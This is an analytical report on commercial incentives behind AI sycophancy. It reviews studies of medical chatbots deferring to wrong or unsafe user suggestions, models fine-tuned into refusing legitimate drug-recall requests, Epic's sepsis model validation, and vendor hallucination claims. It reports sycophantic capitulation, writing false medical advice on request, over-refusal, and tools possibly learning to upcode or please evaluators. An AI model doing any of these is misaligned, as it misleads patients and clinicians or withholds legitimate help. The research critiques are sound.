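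These figures give OpenAI a reason to make users more likely to buy. In April, Battelle (2026) predicted in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* that if the ads performed badly, OpenAI would have no choice but to change its products. An assistant that encouraged a user's wish to buy an expensive camera would probably raise sales more than one that asked whether the old camera still worked. But OpenAI could also improve advertisers' returns by matching ads to users more accurately or charging less. The sales figures don't show that advertising has affected ChatGPT's answers.

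Vendors also have a reason to give up some short-term revenue. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models when an AI service should put ads in its answers. In its model, the best policy is to show an ad only when its immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an answer without one. If an ad brings in 2 cents but reduces the chance that the user will buy a $240 subscription by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 2.4 cents, so the vendor should leave the ad out. The vendor would have more reason to show the ad if it brought in more revenue or if users minded ads less.

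The same calculation could apply to flattery. A vendor would compare the immediate benefit of a pleasing answer with the subscriptions it would lose later if the answer turned out to be bad. It can only make this comparison accurately if it tracks those later losses, which immediate ratings don't measure.

### Buyers who leave

Inflated answers can gain a vendor customers overall if few customers discover the errors. This limits the main commercial argument for honesty, which is that customers will leave when they discover errors. Suppose a vendor has 100 equally valuable customers, and inflated answers help it win 6 more. If 20% of the 106 later discover serious errors and half of those leave, the vendor ends up with about 95 customers. If only 5% discover the errors and half of those leave, it ends up with about 103.

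Anthropic's largest customers can afford to test its models for agreeable or inflated answers. The top five accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. They may also be able to leave fairly easily, since the analyst interviewed by Morningstar called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Most of the 40 million smaller customers lack the budget and staff for systematic testing. Jones and colleagues' experiment with unreliable assistants suggested that experience alone may not reveal the errors to them either.

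Business buyers' best-documented complaint in 2026 was about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate resistance to AI bills in June, two months after Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in number of business customers, according to data from the payments company Ramp. This suggests that buyers switch vendors and push back, but a bill is much easier to check than the accuracy of thousands of answers. Pressure on cost could improve quality if buyers counted the cost of redoing bad work, or lower it if they saved money by checking less.

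In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the risk that users will leave leads the vendor to distort its answers. But the theory treats the AI's accuracy as fixed, so the vendor can respond only by changing how it presents its estimates. A real vendor can also spend money to make the AI more accurate in the fields its customers care about, or advertise its accuracy separately for each field. Either would narrow the gap between the accuracy it advertises and the accuracy it delivers, and the theory predicts little distortion of any kind when that gap is small.

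## Medical chatbots and image readers that defer to the user

A high score on a medical exam, even one a vendor advertises truthfully, is a poor guide to how a chatbot will respond when a patient or doctor suggests a wrong answer. Researchers have tested models with false premises, mistaken opinions about images, and insistent or anxious patients. Almost all the results come from written cases or simulated conversations, and many concern models that vendors have since replaced.

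### Requests with a false premise

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would write false medical advice on request. The prompts asked for a persuasive letter warning people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and telling them to take the generic version instead. This advice makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to object.

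GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47 and Llama 3 70B for 29. When the prompt said the model could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, but the Llama models' results barely changed. When the prompt also included a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and correctly explained why. GPT-4o mini still wrote 19 of the letters.

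The reminder works only if someone knows in advance which fact matters. A patient who didn't know that the two names referred to the same drug would have no reason to include the reminder.

The researchers also fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 examples of good refusals. On cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 30 to 99. The refusals also extended to requests with false premises outside medicine, such as those that treated a writer and the writer's pseudonym as two people.

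But the fine-tuned models also refused reasonable requests. Of 20 legitimate requests, half of them based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "did not lead to over-rejection", which is hard to accept given refusal rates of 25% and 40%. The models explained their refusals, usually by calling the request unrealistic, but that doesn't help a pharmacist announcing a real recall. A recall can affect one manufacturer's version of a drug and not another's, so advice to switch is sometimes right even when the active ingredient is the same.

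All five models date from 2023 or 2024. The results show that these models could fail to use facts they had learned, but do not estimate how current products perform.

### Wrong opinions about images

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EchoBench*, tested 24 models that can read images. The benchmark has 2,122 medical images, including scans, microscope slides and photographs, each with a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis. The researchers added a wrong suggestion from a supposed patient, medical student or doctor, using 90 different wordings. These are the results for the four specialised medical models and three general ones:

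| Model | Correct with no suggestion | Gave the suggested wrong answer | Changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 (medical) | 32.8% | 98.8% | 70.7% |
| Qilin-Med-VL (medical) | 29.8% | 97.7% | 68.6% |
| RadFM (medical) | 23.8% | 77.2% | 58.1% |
| MedDr (medical) | 52.5% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| Grok-2 Vision | 54.9% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 46.0% | 37.2% |

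Yuan and colleagues say in their abstract that most medical models had sycophancy rates above 95%, but only two of the four did. They attribute those two models' poor results mainly to a failure to follow instructions. A model that can barely handle the question may copy whichever option the prompt mentions, which is a different fault from giving up a sound diagnosis to agree with a doctor.

The sycophancy rate also includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. A 2026 review, *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, does not account for this when it reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 45.98% of trials. Claude changed its answer in only 37.2% of trials, and some of those answers had been wrong to begin with, so the true figure must be lower than 37.2%.

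The figures do show a substantial problem for GPT-4.1. It got 33.7% of questions wrong without a suggestion, and gave the suggested answer on 59.2% when there was one. Even if it gave the suggested answer on every question it had originally got wrong, it must also have abandoned a correct answer on at least 25.5% of all questions, which is more than a third of those it had got right. The same calculation for Claude gives a minimum of only 2.7% of all questions.

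These rates are probably higher than ordinary suggestions would produce, because the researchers kept only wordings that had worked in preliminary trials. They report that models were especially susceptible to authority, but the effect varied with the type of authority. GPT-4.1 followed 67.1% of wrong suggestions when a medical student cited a senior figure, and 50.3% when a doctor expressed confidence based on long experience.

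Prompts reduced the problem in the stronger models. Adding one example of blind agreement and one of independent reasoning to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's rate to 33.7% and Claude's to 28.5%, while LLaVA-Med's stayed at 96.1%. Accuracy without a suggestion did not fall. But the researchers tested these prompts only with wrong suggestions, so the models may also have become less willing to accept correct ones.

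*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models in dentistry. In March 2026, the researchers gave five chatbots 200 cases in Turkish, half with images and half in text only, and asked them to name the most likely diagnosis themselves. In one condition, the researchers wrote in the prompt that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible but wrong diagnosis. In another, they attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist radiologist.

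| Model | Correct with no suggestion | Unattributed suggestion | Specialist's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% |

Average accuracy fell from 58.8% with no suggestion to 35.5% with the specialist's suggestion. The researchers asked each question only once per condition, so a few of the changes may be random, but the drop is too large and consistent for chance to explain much of it.

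The models may not have been wrong to give the specialist so much weight. The two specialists who wrote the answer key had independently agreed on 193 of the 200 diagnoses, and a chatbot that is right 59% of the time would usually do better by deferring to people that reliable. The specialist in this experiment was always wrong, so the results describe a worst case rather than the average effect of telling a chatbot what a colleague thinks.

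The chatbots' stated confidence fell from 89.6% to 76.7%, much less than their accuracy did. When they were given the specialist's suggestion, their confidence was no higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so a dentist could not have used it to tell which answers to distrust.

### Patients who insist

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as emergency doctors in October 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played patients who wanted opioids for recent back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or a CT scan for a low-risk headache, all of which guidelines advise against. The patient repeated the request over ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as expressing fear or citing a supposed study. Each model had 75 conversations, and its instructions included the relevant guidelines.

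The models gave in anywhere from never to every time. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which six of them agreed to the request:

| Model | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56% | 32% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

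GPT-5's overall rate was 17.3%, but it ordered half of the unnecessary scans and none of the drugs. Peng and colleagues suggest that models take the risks of opioids more seriously because those risks are immediate and well known, whereas the harm from a needless scan is delayed and diffuse. They did not test this explanation, and GPT-5 Mini's results don't fit it. Success rates varied little with the patient's tactic, from 35.1% to 39.3%, though the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

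The researchers argue that guidelines in a prompt are not enough to ensure safe behaviour. But they told the models both to uphold the guidelines and to balance patient satisfaction, which they called important, with sound advice, so a stricter prompt might work better. The study also included no patient who asked once and accepted the answer, so it can't separate the effect of insistence from a model's willingness to order the scan without it. And because no request was justified, a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's impressive result doesn't establish that it would order a scan for someone who needed one.

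Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, measured what happens as the pressure builds. Their 600 conversations each contain five scripted messages from a user with an unsafe belief, for example that it is fine to take two products containing acetaminophen together. A physician reviewed the safe response for every case. Across 20 models and four system prompts, the share of answers that endorsed the unsafe belief was:

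| User's message | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|
| Asks the question | 5.9% |
| Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| Says friends or family agree | 39.0% |
| Cites an article, video or post | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

Many answers at the third message were noncommittal, so the dip in unsafe answers there was not a recovery. The AI judge also counted any answer that supported the belief as unsafe, even if it included sensible warnings, which raises the totals. Still, most models gave safe advice at first and stopped after a single objection. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, with 21.9% of its answers unsafe, but it gave at least one unsafe answer in half of its conversations.

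Instructing models not to be sycophantic reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 58.0% to 43.9%, but often only delayed them. When models could reason before answering, GPT-OSS-20B deferred to the user 1.8 messages later on average, but Phi-4 Mini deferred slightly sooner.

Other tests have found far lower rates. *Why LLMs Give In* found that 6.99% of answers in longer medical conversations were sycophantic, compared with 2.53% in single exchanges. Two of its models were also tested in MedPRESS. GPT-OSS-120B was sycophantic in 0.41% of the longer conversations in *Why LLMs Give In* and gave unsafe answers 34.9% of the time in MedPRESS. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 9.45% and 65.4%. The studies used different questions, scripts and scoring rules, so neither rate can be treated as a property of the model. As in FIGS, though, single-question tests would have missed much of the problem.

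### A patient's own diagnosis

A patient who insists on a diagnosis may be right, so a model should take a plausible suggestion more seriously than an absurd one. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *The Patient Is Always Right?*. In 1,391 written cases, a simulated patient described symptoms, received a list of likely diagnoses and then objected three times without adding any clinical information. The patient believed they had either a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease or an invented one, such as "Avernex syndrome".

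On average, the nine models moved the close alternative to the top of their list in 32.1% of conversations. Across all three kinds of false belief, the rate was 23.2%. The study, published in October 2026, includes newer commercial models than the others, and they did better:

| Model | Adopted the close alternative | Adopted the invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% | 2.8% |

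Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B adopted the invented disease half the time. The scoring software matches diagnoses by similarity, so the rates for close alternatives may be slightly too high. In 26.4% of cases from the harder of the two datasets, at least one wrong option was similar enough to the right one for the software to count them as the same.

The models also often replaced their first diagnosis with one that neither they nor the patient had proposed as most likely. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of conversations about an invented disease, although it almost never adopted that disease. Patients who expressed doubt without naming a diagnosis caused more changes than most of those who named one. This looks more like a general loss of confidence when someone objects than like agreement. Some changes may have been improvements, since many cases were hard enough that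 the first diagnosis was probably wrong.

The most persuasive patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of dismissal by doctors. Models adopted this patient's belief 43.0% of the time. A history of dismissal is very weak evidence for any particular disease because it is equally compatible with hundreds of them. It still gives a model some reason to consider the claim, since people with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis.

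Medical training can make models more resistant to user pressure, but evidently doesn't always. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a close alternative, compared with 79.2% for the original. It also gave fewer unsafe answers in MedPRESS (47.6% compared with 61.4%). But in EchoBench, LLaVA-Med did much worse than a general model from the family it was built on. The effect of medical training probably depends on whether the model can still follow instructions and weigh evidence afterwards.

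### Anxious patients, preferences and facts

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery which may bleed. Treatment can prevent a rupture but carries its own risks, so it is often hard to choose between treatment and observation. A hospital's specialist team had recommended observation for 49 patients and treatment for 18.

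The researchers gave each case to three chatbots in the patient's voice, either neutrally or with a sentence expressing anxiety about treatment or about leaving the aneurysm alone. They ran every prompt five times and took the most common recommendation:

| Model and patient's mood | Treat | Observe | No clear recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6:** neutral | 24 | 39 | 4 |
| Afraid of treatment | 15 | 39 | 13 |
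| Afraid of no treatment | 19 | 41 | 7 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro:** neutral | 21 | 42 | 4 |
| Afraid of treatment | 24 | 42 | 1 |
| Afraid of no treatment | 20 | 41 | 6 |
| **ChatGPT-5.4:** neutral | 29 | 38 | 0 |
| Afraid of treatment | 29 | 37 | 1 |
| Afraid of no treatment | 32 | 35 | 0 |

None of the chatbots recommended observation more often to patients who feared treatment, as they would have if they had simply told patients what they wanted to hear. Claude mostly hedged, withdrawing a recommendation to treat in ten cases without recommending observation instead. Gemini recommended treatment slightly more often to patients who feared it. When patients feared going without treatment, ChatGPT moved towards recommending it, as expected, but by only three cases.

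Narayan and colleagues attribute these differences to how each company trains its models. For example, they link Claude's hedging to Anthropic's use of a written constitution. They did not test these explanations, and a study of three finished products can't separate the effect of one training method from the products' other differences.

They also conclude that the patient's anxiety moved recommendations away from the specialist team's. Across the three models, 18 changes were away from the team's choice and 10 were towards it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Putting the case in the patient's voice instead of a doctor's, before the patient expressed any emotion, had a larger effect. Recommendations for open surgery to clip the aneurysm fell from 17 to 5 for Gemini and from 17 to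 8 for ChatGPT. Doctors who test a chatbot with a clinical summary may therefore see different advice from what their patients get.

A chatbot can change its recommendation without being sycophantic. Patients may reasonably turn down an operation because it frightens them, and a chatbot that takes this into account is respecting a preference. If it told frightened patients that their aneurysms were less likely to rupture, it would be misstating a fact. The researchers compared the chatbots' recommendations and features of their wording, such as hedging and expressions of empathy, but did not report whether the chatbots misstated the risks, so the study can't distinguish respecting a preference from misstating a fact. The patient's wishes matter less in the emergency simulations, since wanting an antibiotic does not make it work against a virus.

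Even accurate reassurance can harm some patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask repeatedly whether they could have caught a disease from a door handle, and treatment involves learning to tolerate the doubt. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that a chatbot could undermine this by answering instantly, confidently and as often as the patient asks. Relatives, unlike a chatbot, eventually get tired of the question. The argument is plausible, but the researchers say no study has yet tested whether such reassurance interferes with learning to tolerate doubt.

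### Why exam scores are a poor guide

An exam measures how often a model is right when nobody argues with it, but not how often it keeps a right answer when a user objects. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right but abandons 40% of its correct answers under pressure ends up with 54 correct answers. One that gets 80 right and abandons 10% ends up with 72.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they defer to a wrong suggestion. In EchoBench, Grok-2 Vision and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equally accurate, but Grok gave the suggested wrong answer almost twice as often. In the dental study, Gemini 3 was the most accurate model without a suggestion, but it lost half of its accuracy when a specialist suggested a wrong answer. DeepSeek V3.2 was 5.5 points less accurate than Gemini 3 without a suggestion and 11.5 points more accurate when the specialist was wrong.

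Knowledge may still help, since models in EchoBench were less sycophantic in the specialties where they were more accurate. Part of that relationship is automatic, because the sycophancy rate includes mistakes the models would have made anyway, but a model may also be more likely to accept someone else's diagnosis when its own is uncertain. Peng and colleagues saw no consistent link between resistance and a model's size, age or results on medical benchmarks, though they did not formally test for one. The safest conclusion is that a buyer has to measure resistance directly.

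### Real patients and clinicians

None of these experiments tracked what happened to real patients after they received the advice. The aneurysm study used real medical records, but the researchers wrote the patients' messages.

Manoranjan and colleagues describe one reported death. In 2025, an elderly man with leukaemia came to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son contacted two doctors whose study the chatbot had cited, and both contradicted the chatbot. The man eventually agreed to treatment, but too late. A single case can't establish how often this happens, or what he would have decided without the chatbot. It resembles the simulations in that he held to his belief despite strong evidence against it.

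In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, several trainees said they formed their own view before asking a chatbot for a second opinion. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The study did not measure whether the chatbots deferred to the trainees. But a trainee who includes a suspected diagnosis in the question gives the chatbot the same kind of cue that misled the models in the dental study, and may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

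Wrong advice can sway doctors too. Geduk and colleagues cite experiments in which it made physicians less accurate whether it supposedly came from an AI or a radiologist, and in which wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced readers of breast scans. A doctor's mistaken first impression could therefore shape the chatbot's answer, which could then make the doctor more confident in the mistake. The researchers suggest asking the chatbot a neutral question first, and recording both the doctor's opinion and the chatbot's before sharing a suspected diagnosis. They have not tested whether this helps, but it takes little effort, and in their cases the chatbots were considerably more accurate when nobody had suggested an answer.

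## Medical AI sold to hospitals and insurers

Managers usually decide which AI products a hospital or insurer buys, although doctors and patients may be the ones who use them. Before buying, managers see the vendor's accuracy figures, a demonstration and perhaps a pilot. Afterwards, they can track usage and cost. Patients' health is harder to measure and changes for many reasons, so a product can do well by all these measures without making anyone healthier.

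Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, point out that American regulators check whether a medical AI tool works, but not whether it improves care enough to justify its cost. They cite a study that found no clinical validation for almost half of the tools it examined, all of which the Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Hospitals can buy other software, such as billing systems, without this kind of approval.

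### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly if untreated. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent test, which covered about 38,500 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63.

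The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the alerts were correct. Many of the correct alerts were for patients whom doctors were already treating. In about 180 cases, or roughly one in every 38 stays with an alert, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model first and that Michigan's alert threshold was low, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Tuning might have helped, but the threshold was within the range Epic recommended. With a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases, and its AUROC would have been the same because AUROC covers all possible thresholds.

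Elsewhere, the Epic sepsis model also performed poorly on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes, so at least half of the warnings came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

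### Alerts that follow the doctor

Singh explained why his figures differed from Epic's in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, it had built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

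The original model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 p.m., the model's score jumps at 2.15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3. A test that counts every score before 3 p.m. would count this as a 45-minute warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and repeated the test with progressively earlier cut-offs:

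| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of suspicion included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. With only the earlier scores, an alert was about as likely to be right as a random guess, since about 5% of all stays involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) compares this performance to a coin toss.

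The last row probably slightly understates the model's performance. The researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and patients without sepsis often had more time to reach a high one. The model also had less information early in a stay. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole fall from 0.87.

The inflated accuracy figure for Epic's sepsis model came from people's choices about what to count as sepsis and which scores to include. The model had not learned to please anyone. It was a regression with fixed weights, and Epic did not train it on doctors' approval. A chatbot that has learned from ratings to agree with users has a different fault, which a vendor might have to retrain it to fix. A different test was enough to correct the accuracy figure for Epic's model, but it would not have made the model useful.

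### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which it trained on a standard clinical definition of sepsis and which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. At each one, they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the cases included in the analysis:

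| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Epic had told the researchers that its own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were about right. The new model also performed better than the old one at every site, and its accuracy barely fell when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. But it still produced many false alarms, and nurses and doctors at Michigan would have to deal with 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

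The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless one is available. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. If those cases counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of all cases there.

The outcome measure may still favour the model. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to order both could therefore count as correct partly because of those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The measure would also not count a patient whose sepsis nobody treated as a miss.

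Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from clinicians. In 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals, the revised model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. The highest figure was for a definition based on the one the US government uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, so that figure might appeal most to a hospital worried about its official record.

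The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from very ill patients. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under the standard clinical definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A buyer would learn little from the higher figure about how the model would perform on the wards.

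The AUROC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order, while a measure of how often alerts are right rose. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model depended on doctors' suspicions, because both changes could occur if the analysis left mostly patients who were ill enough for a doctor to order the test. Under the same definition, the AUROC didn't fall when they excluded scores from after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures.

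Neither study measured whether the model saved lives. Epic has cited a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at one health system that adopted its model and a 7% fall at another. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because deaths can fall for other reasons, such as a simultaneous training campaign. An imperfect alert could still help. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2022 in which a sepsis warning system for emergency clinicians and pharmacists led to faster antibiotic treatment.

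Hospitals have been slow to change models despite better evidence. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the revised model, but more than 100 still had the original. Epic has since pointed out that the pooled results mostly concern its first-generation models (TechTarget, *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is a fair defence of the new model, but the results still matter for patients in hospitals that run the old one.

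### Pieces Technologies and a very small error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. The company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold.

In September 2024, Pieces Technologies reached a settlement with Texas over allegations that it had made false and misleading statements about its products' accuracy and safety, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals were using the products. The state said its investigation had found the advertised error rates "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of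 inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the figures were false. It requires Pieces to define any such measure and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*.

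The requirement to define the measure is important because an error rate means little without a denominator. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors. If the rate were per 100,000 statements, and each summary contained 50 statements, there would be about 2,700. The total also depends on what counts as severe, and the company said the industry still lacked a system for classifying hallucinations by risk. An omitted drug allergy might not count, since a hallucination usually means something the model has invented.

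No hospital could have checked the advertised rate in an ordinary pilot. If staff examined 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors, they could only be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 300 per 100,000. To confirm a rate below 1 per 100,000, they would have to examine about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, one person would need more than 12 years of full-time work.

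### AI note-taking

AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note. Their benefits are easier for a buyer to see. In a 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Estiri cites studies from 2024 and 2025, covering more than 2.5 million uses, that found savings of about 20 minutes a day and less burnout. Estiri accepts that this is valuable but describes it as automating a clerical task.

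Time saved is a poor measure of the notes' accuracy. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends one extra minute checking each note would use up the whole saving. If a hospital judges the tool mainly by the time it saves, doctors who check carefully will make it look worse. An invented symptom or a missing allergy may do no harm until another doctor relies on the note months later, and by then the hospital may have extended the contract.

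Hospitals also have a financial reason to like these tools. Jain and colleagues explain that a licence adds to a hospital's technology costs without directly bringing in revenue. Hospitals may therefore justify the cost with lower staff turnover, extra appointments in the time saved, or better documentation for billing.

Higher bills can have an innocent explanation. Suppose a doctor discusses a patient's diabetes and kidney disease but is too busy to write down the kidney disease. If an AI records both, the hospital may be able to charge more for work the doctor did. But if the AI adds kidney disease because of one borderline test result that nobody discussed, the hospital charges extra without having done extra work. This is upcoding, or recording more serious illness than the facts justify. Revenue rises by the same amount in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart from billing totals.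 To do that, someone would have to compare the notes with recordings of the appointments and check whether the patients received care for the extra diagnoses.

The incentive is stronger when the vendor takes a share of the gain. Jain and colleagues describe coding software whose vendor charges a base fee plus a percentage of the additional revenue. They warn that this arrangement may tempt the vendor to overstate how ill patients are, but they do not estimate how often this happens or measure how note-taking tools affect bills.

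A note-taking tool could also learn evaluator-pleasing behaviour in training. If a vendor trained it on which drafts doctors signed without changes, it might learn to write plausible notes that doctors don't bother to correct. If the vendor trained it on revenue, it might learn to upcode without being told to. More honest marketing would not remove these learned faults, which Epic's first sepsis model did not have.

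### Tools for insurers

An AI tool can do what an insurer wants and still harm the patient. Some insurers use AI to help decide how much care a patient should get after leaving hospital. Suppose the software predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing home, while her doctor recommends 20. At $500 a day, following the software saves the insurer $3,000. A vendor paid 20% of the savings would earn $600 whether or not she had recovered by day 14.

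Jain and colleagues warn that performance-based pay for these tools may lead to decisions that override clinicians and deny care to older people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's standard health insurance for that age group. They also describe a ProPublica investigation into an algorithm that could be adjusted to produce more denials, with promised savings of $3 for every $1 spent. These are allegations about how companies use such tools. Jain and colleagues give no figures for how many patients lost care they needed. A shorter stay is not necessarily harmful, because some patients stay longer than they need to.

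The same paper mentions allegations that companies used FDA-cleared screening tools to add diagnoses to patients' records without providing any further care. Medicare pays Medicare Advantage plans more for patients with more serious recorded illnesses, so insurers can gain from added diagnoses. They can also gain from shorter stays. A tool could therefore satisfy an insurer by overstating how ill patients are in their records and understating how much care they need.

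### Payments and the capacity to test

Vendors also pay some of the people and organisations that judge their products. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) reports $59.3 million in payments to 46,315 American clinicians between 2017 and 2023, with the annual total rising from $5.3 million to $14.5 million. Payments averaged about $1,280 per clinician, but the money was concentrated in a few specialties. Food or drink went to 96.9% of the recipients.

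The researchers did not test whether the payments affected purchases. They cite earlier work in which doctors were substantially more likely to use implants from companies that had paid them, though companies may also pay doctors who already like their products. Some payments may cover useful training. None of the FDA-approved devices used a large language model, so the figures do not include payments for chatbots or note-taking tools.

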